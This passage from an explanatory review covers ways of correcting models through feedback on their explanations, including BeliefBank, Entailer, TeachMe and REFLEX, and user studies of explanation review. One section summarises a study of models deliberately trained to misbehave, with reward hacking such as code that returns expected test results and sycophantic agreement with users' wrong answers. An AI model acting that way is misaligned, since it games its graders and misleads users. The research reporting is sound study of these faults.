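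A repaired model should do well on cases where the cue no longer goes with the answer. If no such cases exist, the developer can edit the cue, preferably in more than one way. The two replacements for the gel improved accuracy by 6 and 32 points, so either figure alone would have been misleading. Testing the model on the cue alone and on the relevant part alone can then show whether it now relies on different evidence or has learned less overall. If the developer also presents heatmaps, at least some should come from a method not used in training.

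Another test is to repeat the correction with meaningless feedback. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the correct markings with arbitrary ones and compared the resulting accuracy with that of an uncorrected model.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Digits: correct markings | Digits: arbitrary markings | Clothing: correct markings | Clothing: arbitrary markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
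| Altered copies | +20.0 | +0.3 | +29.4 | −1.2 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| Influence functions | +20.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | −37.3 |

Almost all of the benefit from the gradient penalty and the altered copies came from the content of the feedback. On the digits, contextual decomposition helped nearly as much with arbitrary markings as with correct ones, so its success there is weak evidence that the network learned what the person wanted to teach it. Influence functions worked well with correct markings, but arbitrary ones left the network much worse than it was without correction.

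The developer should also inspect the corrected model for new faults. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some pictures, a possible shortcut they hadn't known about. Ghitu and colleagues warn that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more heavily on others. A test that varies only the original cue would miss this, because the new cue would still predict the right answer in the test data.

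## Can explanations find and repair contradictory beliefs?

The corrections so far dealt with cues in the input, such as a patch in a picture or a name in a review. An explanation written in sentences can expose another kind of fault, because the sentences can be false or contradict the model's other answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) records an exchange in which a language model answered that oxygen is colourless, and then that it is blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, but that the gas plants produce is green.

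Researchers in this area call such answers the model's beliefs. An early draft of the BeliefBank paper, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), starts from the idea that a system believes something if it acts as if it were true. A system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer however the question is worded, and should also answer that eagles lay eggs and have feathers. No system is perfectly consistent, so belief in this sense comes in degrees. Most of the experiments below use a simpler test and count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. This test requires no theory of what happens inside the model, but rewording the question may make a "belief" disappear.

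### Making a model contradict itself

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for contradictions in a model that compares two sentences. The model writes an explanation of how the sentences are related. A second network then reads only the explanation and decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The search for contradictions works backwards from the explanations:

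1. A program takes one of the model's explanations and turns it into a contradictory statement. It either deletes a "not" or moves the content into a sentence pattern typical of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Another model, trained to run in reverse, receives the first sentence and the contradictory statement. It writes a new second sentence that might lead to that statement.
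3. The original model explains the new pair of sentences, and the program checks whether the explanation matches the contradictory statement exactly.

In one case, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model explained that snowboarding is done outside. When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the model explained that snowboarding is *not* done outside, and the label changed to "contradiction".

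Starting from 9,824 test cases, the method found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 82% came from realistic sentences, which would leave about 443 of the 540. They also made three attempts to find contradictions by reading through examples, and found none. A person reviewing explanations one at a time would therefore probably have missed the problem.

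A contradictory pair of explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided or the model decided badly in at least one case. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that detects a dog in a picture when asked one question and misses it when asked another. Its two explanations contradict each other, yet both could be faithful. In the snowboarding case, the label depends on the explanation by design, so the false statement did affect the answer.

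*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search faster with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. Its program adds or removes a "not", replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one. On a later model called WT5, the program found contradictions for 12.9% of the test cases in 40 minutes, compared with 2.2% in ten days for the 2019 method.

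More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On a set of common-sense questions, people gave WT5's explanations an average quality score of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for another model, CAGE. But the search found contradictions for 0.95% of test cases with WT5 and 0.42% with CAGE.

Jang and colleagues then tried to prevent contradictions by looking up facts about the things in the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, and adding those facts to the input. CAGE's contradiction rate fell from 0.42% to 0.11%. The rate for a third model, NILE, which compares sentences, fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. WT5's rate on the same sentence task fell from 12.9% to 11.5%, which was not statistically significant. On average, about a fifth of the contradictory cases found after the repair were new.

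### Flipping the cheapest beliefs

BeliefBank repairs contradictions outside the model. It stores the model's yes-or-no answers and compares them using rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each belief has a weight, the model's confidence in its answer, and each rule has a weight for how firmly it should hold. A solver then looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost:

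cost = λ · (sum of the weights of all flipped beliefs) + (sum of the weights of all broken rules)

The number λ balances the two sums. The first discourages overruling the model, and the second discourages leaving contradictions in place.

Here is an example with invented weights and λ set to 1. A model affirms that a swallow is a bird (0.9) and that a swallow has gills (0.6), and denies that a swallow is a fish (0.7). One rule states that anything with gills is a fish (0.8), and another that no bird is a fish (1.0). The main options are:

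| Change | Cost of flipped beliefs | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Has gills" becomes false | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Is a fish" becomes true | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| "Is a fish" becomes true and "is a bird" becomes false | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The solver flips "a swallow has gills" because that carries the smallest penalty. If the model's confidence in that belief had been 0.85, changing nothing and leaving the contradiction would have carried the smallest penalty.

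Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. They took the rules from ConceptNet and another database and filtered the ConceptNet ones by hand. The model answered "yes" far too often, for example affirming that a poodle is a bathroom. It affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it affirmed were true.

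Besides using the solver, the researchers tried reminding the model of three of its earlier answers before each new question. For example, the model answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when reminded that swallows are not fish. The table shows the results after all the questions. Consistency is the share of rules that the system's beliefs obey, counting only rules whose condition the system believes.

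| Version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Reminders chosen at random from beliefs about the same animal or plant | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Reminders most likely to clash with a wrong answer | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | about 95% |

Using the solver together with the most relevant reminders raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6%. However, the researchers labelled only some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same kinds of rules that the solver enforces, so part of the improvement in accuracy may come from how the test was labelled.

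The solver also made new mistakes. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this. Rats have tails and, according to the stored beliefs, catch mice, and each such fact weakly suggested a cat. Together, these weak rules outweighed a strong one against rats being felines, because the solver adds up the weights even when the rules rely on something as unspecific as having a tail. Suppose the penalty is 0.9 for flipping the belief and another 1.0 for breaking the strong rule, or 1.9 in total. Six weak rules with a weight of 0.3 each add up to 1.8, which is not enough to flip the belief, but a seventh brings the total to 2.1.

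In a brief test of human feedback, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, six on average, that BeliefBank had stored after the first tenth of the questions. The corrections raised the final F1 and consistency by two percentage points each, not counting the corrected beliefs themselves.

### Correcting a false premise

BeliefBank's user sees a list of beliefs but not how they lead to an answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained a language model to support its answers with short proofs. For each possible answer, the model writes several sets of premises from which the answer might follow. It then checks whether it believes each premise, and whether it believes that the answer follows from them. The score of a one-step proof is

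score = s(p₁) · s(p₂) · … · s(step)

where s(p₁) is the model's confidence in the first premise and s(step) its confidence in the inference. Entailer can try to prove the premises in the same way, and it keeps a longer proof only if this raises the score. It finally chooses the answer with the highest score.

For example, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but confident that the suit is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. With invented confidences of 0.98 and 0.97 in the premises and 0.95 in the inference, the proof scores about 0.90, which could be much higher than the model's confidence when it answers the question directly.

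A model can also generate a proof of something false. An early version of Entailer generated a proof that a rabbit has six legs, using the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The researchers had crowdworkers mark the false premises and invalid inferences in such proofs, then used the results as training material.

On two sets of science questions, OBQA and QuaRTz, Entailer's best version answered 75.2% and 75.4% correctly. The same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly. Six people from the researchers' institute compared 100 of Entailer's proofs with explanations from another system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. All 100 proofs were for correct answers, whereas debugging mostly involves proofs of wrong ones.

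The researchers also studied 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. A false belief caused about a third of these errors, and correcting beliefs would have addressed only those. Nearly half came from faulty reasoning, such as a premise that repeated the conclusion, and the rest came from ambiguous or otherwise faulty questions.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, which adds user feedback to Entailer. The paper gives the example of asking whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe first answers yes, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe gives the same answer again, but its new proof contains the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks this premise as false, and TeachMe then correctly answers no.

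TeachMe stores the user's two corrections in a memory. If someone later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe searches the memory for sentences that share words with the question and finds "A magnet cannot attract copper". It gives the model up to five such sentences along with the question and, for each sentence, has the model attempt a proof that starts with it.

The paper presents TeachMe as a modern version of what TEIRESIAS was built to do in the 1970s. But MYCIN's inference engine applied the expert's new rule exactly as written, whereas TeachMe's model can still reject a proof based on the user's sentence. That sentence can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

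### Does the teaching carry over?

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, a program took the most important fact from a proof that crowdworkers had written for that question and added it to TeachMe's memory. The researchers then measured TeachMe's accuracy on new questions.

| Accuracy on new questions | OBQA | QuaRTz |
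|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering directly | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe before teaching | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe after teaching | 77.0% | 75.9% |

The program gave feedback on only 25% to 30% of the training questions, yet the results came within about one percentage point of those with feedback on every question. Users may therefore be able to focus on the questions the system gets wrong. But part of the gain only made up for the accuracy TeachMe lost by relying on proofs. Compared with direct answers, TeachMe gained 1.8 points on each set.

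The memory also helped only if the new questions shared facts with the training questions. OBQA already had this overlap, but QuaRTz was deliberately split by topic, so the researchers reshuffled its questions. In 50 cases where TeachMe still failed, the most common problem was that the search missed a needed fact that was in the memory (54%). In another 24%, the fact was not in the memory.

Eight people from the researchers' own organisation then taught TeachMe. The researchers chose 31 questions that depended on five facts and were difficult for TeachMe. Each person corrected TeachMe on five of these questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and the other 26 served as the test. Accuracy on the test rose from 38% to 55%.

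Users mostly supplied missing information. They gave TeachMe a new fact to use in 37% of their actions, added a missing fact in 24%, and marked a fact as false in 12%. The experiment therefore gives only limited evidence about correcting false beliefs. It also had no comparison group that wrote down useful facts without seeing the proofs.

Across all eight users, 41 test answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. One correction, "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate", caused a change of each kind. It helped TeachMe answer a question about how birds find locations. But TeachMe also retrieved it for a question about which animal uses gills to breathe in water, where it shifted the scores slightly and changed the answer from salmon to penguins. About a fifth of the answers that changed from wrong to right had a bad proof.

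TeachMe's user has to know the missing or correct fact. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) tried to use feedback that only points out a problem. Their system, MERCURIE, draws a graph of events that help or hinder each other to explain how new information would strengthen or weaken a conclusion. A second model receives the graph and a comment on it, such as that two of its events overlap, and produces a better graph.

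The paper reports 40% fewer inconsistencies, with the average per graph falling from 2.11 to 1.25, but these were repeated events rather than contradictory beliefs. Two people had looked at 100 graphs and found repetitions in 70% of them, but checking so many events was hard work, so the researchers wrote a program to give the comments instead. A separate classifier judged the new information correctly 82.0% of the time without a graph, 82.5% with the original graphs and 83.3% with the corrected ones. Correcting the graphs therefore accounted for about 0.7 of the 1.2 percentage points gained.

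### When feedback conflicts with what is already there

A memory like TeachMe's can accumulate contradictions, since users may disagree or have different circumstances in mind. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues left this problem open. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied a general form of it called belief revision, which concerns how a set of beliefs should change when a new one is added.

Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, propose applying this theory to feedback on explanations. They describe a classifier by a set of rules, K, which includes its predictions for known cases and more general rules that explain them. The user's feedback is another rule, r, and K * r is the revised set. They consider three situations:

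- **Development.** One developer is debugging the model, so the feedback takes priority and anything that conflicts with it has to change.
- **Evaluation.** Several people are giving feedback, so neither the feedback nor the existing rules automatically take priority. The revision may change both.
- **Deployment.** Many users can give feedback on a finished product, so the existing rules take priority. The revision accepts only what is compatible with them.

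Suppose a pneumonia model has a rule that patients under 60 with asthma are at low risk, and a doctor objects that all patients with asthma are at high risk. During development, the doctor's rule would replace the old one. After deployment, the revision might apply the doctor's rule only to patients aged 60 and over, which would leave the dangerous rule in place. Rago and Martinez warn that accepting part of a rule can also introduce bias, for example if that part covers only some groups of people.

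The theory includes requirements, called postulates, that a revision method should meet. "Success" requires the revised set to include the feedback, which suits development but not deployment. "Relevance" allows the method to remove an old rule only if it contributes to a conflict, and Rago and Martinez consider this desirable in all three situations. "Uniformity" requires the method to keep the same old rules for any two pieces of feedback that conflict with the existing rules in exactly the same way.

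These revisions change a description of the classifier but not the classifier itself, so the two can drift apart as feedback accumulates. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this drift by how often the classifier agrees with a rule on the known cases the rule covers. If a rule covers 50 patients and the classifier agrees on 45 of them, the agreement is 0.9. A low value could prompt the developer to retrain the classifier. The proposal is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence on whether people would find such revisions useful.

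### Letting the model supply the rules

BeliefBank depends on rules that people collected for a narrow subject. REFLEX, described in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), gets its rules from the model itself. It uses Entailer to write proofs for every possible answer to a question, then for the premises of those proofs, and so on. It also adds the opposite of each statement, since the model should believe exactly one of the two. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question. As in BeliefBank, a solver then flips whichever set of beliefs gives the lowest total penalty.

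One question was about what happens when someone heats ice. The model rated as false the statement that this would leave a puddle, although it rated as true that heating ice melts it, that melting ice causes a puddle, and that these two statements together imply the first. REFLEX changed the rating of the first statement to true, which led to the right answer.

| | EntailmentBank | OBQA | QuaRTz |
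|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, model alone | 87.0% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Consistency, with REFLEX | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, model alone | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy, with REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by about 8 to 11 percentage points on all three sets of questions, while accuracy hardly changed. The system can remove a contradiction by making a correct belief wrong. In one example, the model believed strongly that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. Its correct belief that deltas cannot always provide fresh water clashed with those two, so REFLEX flipped it. By contrast, the random reminders in BeliefBank raised F1 by 8.5 points without making the beliefs more consistent.

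The difference between REFLEX and BeliefBank probably comes from the source of their rules. People had checked BeliefBank's rules, so enforcing them added knowledge that the model lacked or had failed to use. REFLEX has only the model's own statements, so its solver cannot recognise a false belief that the model's other beliefs support. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, uncorrected false beliefs contributed to about 30%, and missing rules to another 30%. A person could supply the outside knowledge. Kassner and colleagues suggest asking users about the parts of the network where the model is least certain, but they did not test this or study whether users understand the networks.

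REFLEX's proofs are faithful to how the whole system reaches an answer, because the solver determines the answer using the network of beliefs. The paper does not claim that they are faithful to the language model inside, which produces its confidence in each statement in some unknown way. In the puddle example, the model's direct answer did not follow from the proof it could write. Someone who corrects a premise in such a proof changes what the solver works with, but may not affect whatever made the model give its original answer.

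REFLEX also does not change the language model, which on its own would still deny that heating ice leaves a puddle. Kassner and colleagues suggest using the repaired beliefs to train the model further. They left open how well the approach works with models larger than theirs, which had 11 billion parameters.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers train language models for consistency, usually without human feedback. In consistency training, the model learns to give similar outputs even when the prompt is reworded or the answer is generated in a different way. Most of the training data comes from the model itself, which makes the method cheap.

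Suppose a model affirms a false statement 60% of the time, and a developer trains it towards the majority of three of its answers. The majority will be false 65% of the time, so the training makes the false belief more common. If the model had affirmed the statement only 30% of the time, the majority would be false only 22% of the time, and training would help.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

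- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes the model harmful on other subjects too.
- **Shortcuts:** the model relies on cues such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

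The table shows how often the training reduced each fault. The last two columns give the average change for two methods that use pairs of prompts, where one prompt is plain and the other has a cue that provokes the fault. The first method trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and the second trains it to have the same internal activity for both.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased | Same output: change in misbehaviour | Same internal activity: change in misbehaviour |
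|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Shortcuts | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Consistency training usually reduced the first two faults but made sycophancy worse, and it had no reliable effect on shortcuts. Africa and Mani think the results differed because some faults are more stable than others. Reward hacking took many forms, whereas the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. The sycophantic models often flattered the user even when the prompt contained no cue, so training them to respond the same way with and without a cue reinforced the flattery. Earlier studies had used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy, but in models that usually answered prompts without a cue properly.

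Developers picking the wrong answer from several candidates, as in the majority example, was not the whole cause. The scores used to choose among answers had little connection with misbehaviour, and training on a single unselected answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking. But this simpler training did not increase sycophancy, so choosing or revising answers may still contribute to that fault.

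The harm also depended on the model's earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models not trained on human feedback, but had almost no effect (−0.2 points) in versions that were. Most current chatbots resemble the second group. All the faults were artificial, so it is unclear how closely the results apply to faults that arise by accident. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and retesting the model for misbehaviour afterwards.

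## How well do people judge and correct explanations?

Many tests so far have replaced the human feedback provider with a program that always knew the right correction. Real people overlook faults, defer to the model, get frustrated and make their own mistakes. Researchers have studied these problems in experiments with crowdworkers, students and healthcare workers.

### Which corrections people make

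*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways for people to teach a classifier that selects the cases for them to label. Some people only gave labels, some also saw the model's prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with attributions. The attributions helped people judge how far to trust the model and led them to give richer feedback. But they took more mental effort, and people's judgements moved towards the model's, an effect known as anchoring.

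People gave feedback selectively, commenting on the few features whose importance differed most from what they expected and ignoring the others. They were also bad at numerical corrections, especially the laypeople. A person may rightly feel that a feature counts for too much without knowing whether its weight should be 0.3 or 0.1. Selective feedback matters because some correction methods treat features without feedback as correct. The gradient penalty, for example, does nothing about a feature that nobody has marked.

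People can give a model feedback by naming words, without having to give numbers. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), people reviewed 20 emails that a Naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half of them saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. A third of the participants gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words the classifier should base its label on. The researchers ran the experiment twice with 180 people each time, first with a weak classifier trained on 16 emails and then with a strong one trained on 200.

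After the sessions, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the classifier by adding the labelled emails to its training data. If a person had named a word, the researchers also raised its weight by 20% for the sport the person had chosen and lowered it by 20% for the other.

| Average accuracy | Before feedback | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
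| Strong classifier | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Both kinds of feedback helped the weak classifier, but seeing the explanations changed the gain by less than 0.2 percentage points. Most participants knew enough about hockey and baseball to give good advice without knowing what the classifier had got wrong. Also, the weak classifier's main problem was a lack of examples. If it had relied on a shortcut such as "Posting", people who hadn't seen an explanation would have had no reason to mention the word.

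The explanations influenced which words people chose. With the weak classifier, 28% of the words chosen by people who saw the highlights were among the classifier's top three, compared with 21% for people who didn't. With the strong classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. This may be mild anchoring, though it didn't measurably reduce accuracy.

### Local fixes that add up to a worse model

A correction can be right for one case and still make the model worse. Suppose a classifier labels the review "never a boring moment" negative because of the word "boring". A person removes the word from the classifier's vocabulary, and it now labels this review correctly. But if "boring" occurs in 50 reviews and 45 of them are negative, the change can help with at most five reviews and removes useful evidence for the other 45.

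Wu, Weld and Heer studied such mistakes in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), using experiments with people and computer simulations. On average, letting people interactively choose a sentiment classifier's features did not improve it. Their changes could make it worse on new texts by fitting the existing examples too closely. A person who has looked at the training examples may reinforce a chance pattern that the model has already learned from them.

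The workers who deleted words from the newsgroup classifier, by contrast, improved its accuracy on web pages. The names and message headers they deleted were no use outside the newsgroups, whereas a word like "boring" usually does express an opinion. Deleting a feature is therefore safer when it is clearly irrelevant everywhere than when it merely misled the model in the example shown. It also helps to show people the wider effects of a change, as EluciDebug did.

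### Does giving feedback restore trust or lower it?

People may stop using a model if they lose trust in it, or stop checking it if they trust it too much. With the weak email classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and giving feedback did the opposite. The worst combination was therefore explanations without a chance to give feedback. The strong classifier frustrated people less (2.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9), and neither explanations nor feedback significantly changed their frustration. However, people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the strong classifier less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation.

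*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback to an AI system lowered people's trust in it. The researchers showed 153 crowdworkers three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes that they had placed themselves but presented as an AI system's face detections. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the system learned from this between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

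The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even if it had improved. Whether people corrected boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember.

The way people gave feedback could explain why the two studies disagree. In the face task, only mistakes required extra work. In the email task, people labelled every email or named words for it, whether the classifier was right or wrong, so the work didn't draw attention to errors in the same way. The systems' accuracy is a less likely explanation, since the face system averaged 80%, close to the weak email classifier's 76.5%.

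The questions about trust also differed. The email reviewers who gave feedback were told that the classifier would learn from them, then said whether they would trust it with their boss's emails. They never saw the updated version, so their answers could reflect hope that it would be better. The face reviewers watched the system for three rounds, then said whether it had performed reliably. The studies agree better on perceived accuracy, because naming words lowered people's ratings of the weak email classifier's accuracy even though it raised their trust.

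The same researchers studied the problem again in Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Their first experiment, with 107 people, tested the effect of correcting boxes separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed, but this time their trust was not significantly lower. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so the experiment was not an independent replication, and with fewer people it may have missed a small effect.

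The other two experiments, with 144 crowdworkers and 94 students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Everyone saw the five words that contributed most to each prediction, and some could change the list. The researchers expected changing the list to feel less like correcting mistakes, because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. This fits their expectation but doesn't show that it was right, since the tasks also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of pictures.

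The system's accuracy stayed at 80% in all three experiments. Yet people reviewing faces thought it was getting worse, and people reviewing text thought it was getting better, including those who had no reason to believe it was changing. By the third round, the students also rated the explanations as more relevant than in the first. The classifier had not changed, and the researchers had planted a fault in it by making "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count towards history. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people were adjusting to the system's reasoning. If so, late in a session a reviewer may accept a fault that they would have marked at the start.

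Many people also expect models to correct themselves. Among the 60 people who gave the weak email classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had got wrong. Only 13% explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

### Does the order of the cases matter?

First impressions could also affect a reviewer's work. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system do well early on came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes. People who saw errors early underestimated it. This would be a problem for explanatory interactive learning, in which an algorithm usually decides the order of the cases. But the participants in that study chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the system.

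Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 713 people corrected explanations. Each picture contained a blurred face and a box that supposedly marked the part of the picture that had led a classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

In the first experiment (359 people), 60% of the 40 boxes were right. For one group, the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second; for another, it fell from 80% to 40%; and for the third, it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment (354 people), each group started with a session in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right. After a supposed model update, everyone did the same second session.

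The order made little difference. In every group, people's boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in the first experiment and 78% in the final session of the second. The clearest effect occurred in the first experiment, when the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. People who had seen many errors early placed boxes that overlapped with 19% of the model's box, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they followed the model slightly less. Ratings of trust and accuracy hardly differed. The order of the two sessions had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model, perhaps because they reset their expectations after the update.

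Difficulty mattered much more than order. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy pictures and 62% in hard ones. Coverage was 80% when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong and people had to move it. The box had a fixed size, so a misplaced one would also give the model feedback that part of the background was relevant.

These results are reassuring mainly for faults that are easy to see. The blur made the faces harder to find, but everyone knew that the box belonged on the face. A person reviewing the pneumonia model would need to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Order might matter more for such judgements, since it had its clearest effect here on hard pictures. The classifier was also fictitious, so the corrections did not change a model.

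### Healthcare workers and their training data

In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 70 healthcare workers tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The data came from 768 women and contained many implausible zeros. Participants had 15 minutes to change the training data, for example by dropping a measurement, limiting its range or choosing automatic corrections. The model retrained after each attempt.

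One group saw explanations of the model, which showed the importance of each measurement and the main decision rules. Another saw explanations of the data, including the spread of values and possible errors. A third group saw both, and 89% of its members raised the model's accuracy above its starting 80%, compared with 40% to 59% of people in the other groups. The third group found the task more demanding than the others did, but their trust in the system and understanding of it were about the same.

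Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers suggested why explanations of the model were not enough. Participants relied on their own knowledge of which measurements matter, and a ranking didn't tell them what to change. One participant who had raised the accuracy said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Another thought some specialists would consider insulin important but nurses would not, so the choice of expert may affect the correction.

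The gains in accuracy are weak evidence that medical knowledge improved the model. Participants saw the test accuracy after every attempt and kept their best version, so trial and error could account for part of the gain. The researchers also excluded 22 of the 92 people recruited because those people had not finished the tasks or the questions. The group with both kinds of explanation was the smallest, with 18 people. If its harder task made struggling participants give up, the comparison favours that group. A medically sound correction can also lower test accuracy, as changing the asthma term in the pneumonia model might.

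A follow-up study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), gave 74 healthcare workers both kinds of explanation. Half of them changed the data themselves, and half could only choose from automatic corrections. In the first group, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the second. Here too, accuracy was the only measure of a better model.

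Changing the data by hand took more clicks but did not significantly affect trust. Some participants worried about damaging medical data, and some became sceptical when their changes lowered the accuracy.

### Finding errors in written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which gives people something to check besides the answer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the layout of the steps affects how well people find errors. Each of 125 undergraduates reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong calculation.

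One group read plain text. The other groups saw a summary of the problem with colour-coded numbers and could step through the solution, shown as separate blocks of text, simplified computer code or a diagram.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Separate blocks of text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
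| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly better at judging solutions and finding the wrong step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant. Finding the wrong step is the better measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The summary and colours may have caused some of the improvement, since the plain text had neither.

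Students who read plain text failed to find the wrong step about a third of the time, even though the problems were meant for schoolchildren. People would probably miss more errors in subjects where they can't work out the answer themselves. Finding a wrong step also doesn't correct the model. If the written reasoning is unfaithful, that step may not have affected the model's answer.

### Choosing people, explanations and safeguards

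Laypeople can judge whether a box is on a face or whether a word is related to hockey. But when the right correction depends on how the data came about, as in the asthma example, developers need someone who knows the field, and possibly more than one kind of specialist. Familiarity with the explanations does not replace this knowledge, and may even make people less critical. Short sessions and a random order of cases are easy precautions.

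Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend giving users a way to provide feedback along with explanations, and telling them whether and how the model will learn from it. Developers can ask reviewers which features should count and in which direction, and let a program set the size of the change. If reviewers need several kinds of explanation, the healthcare workers' comments suggest starting with a summary and showing the details on request.

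Before accepting a correction, developers should test the model on cases that the reviewer has not seen. This guards against fixes that work only on the cases reviewed and against repeated attempts to raise a displayed score. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya and colleagues) also recommends that the system keep earlier versions so that people can undo changes, and warn them if they remove too much of the training data.

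Their participants suggested that colleagues approve each change. Suppose three reviewers each judge a proposed correction rightly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,
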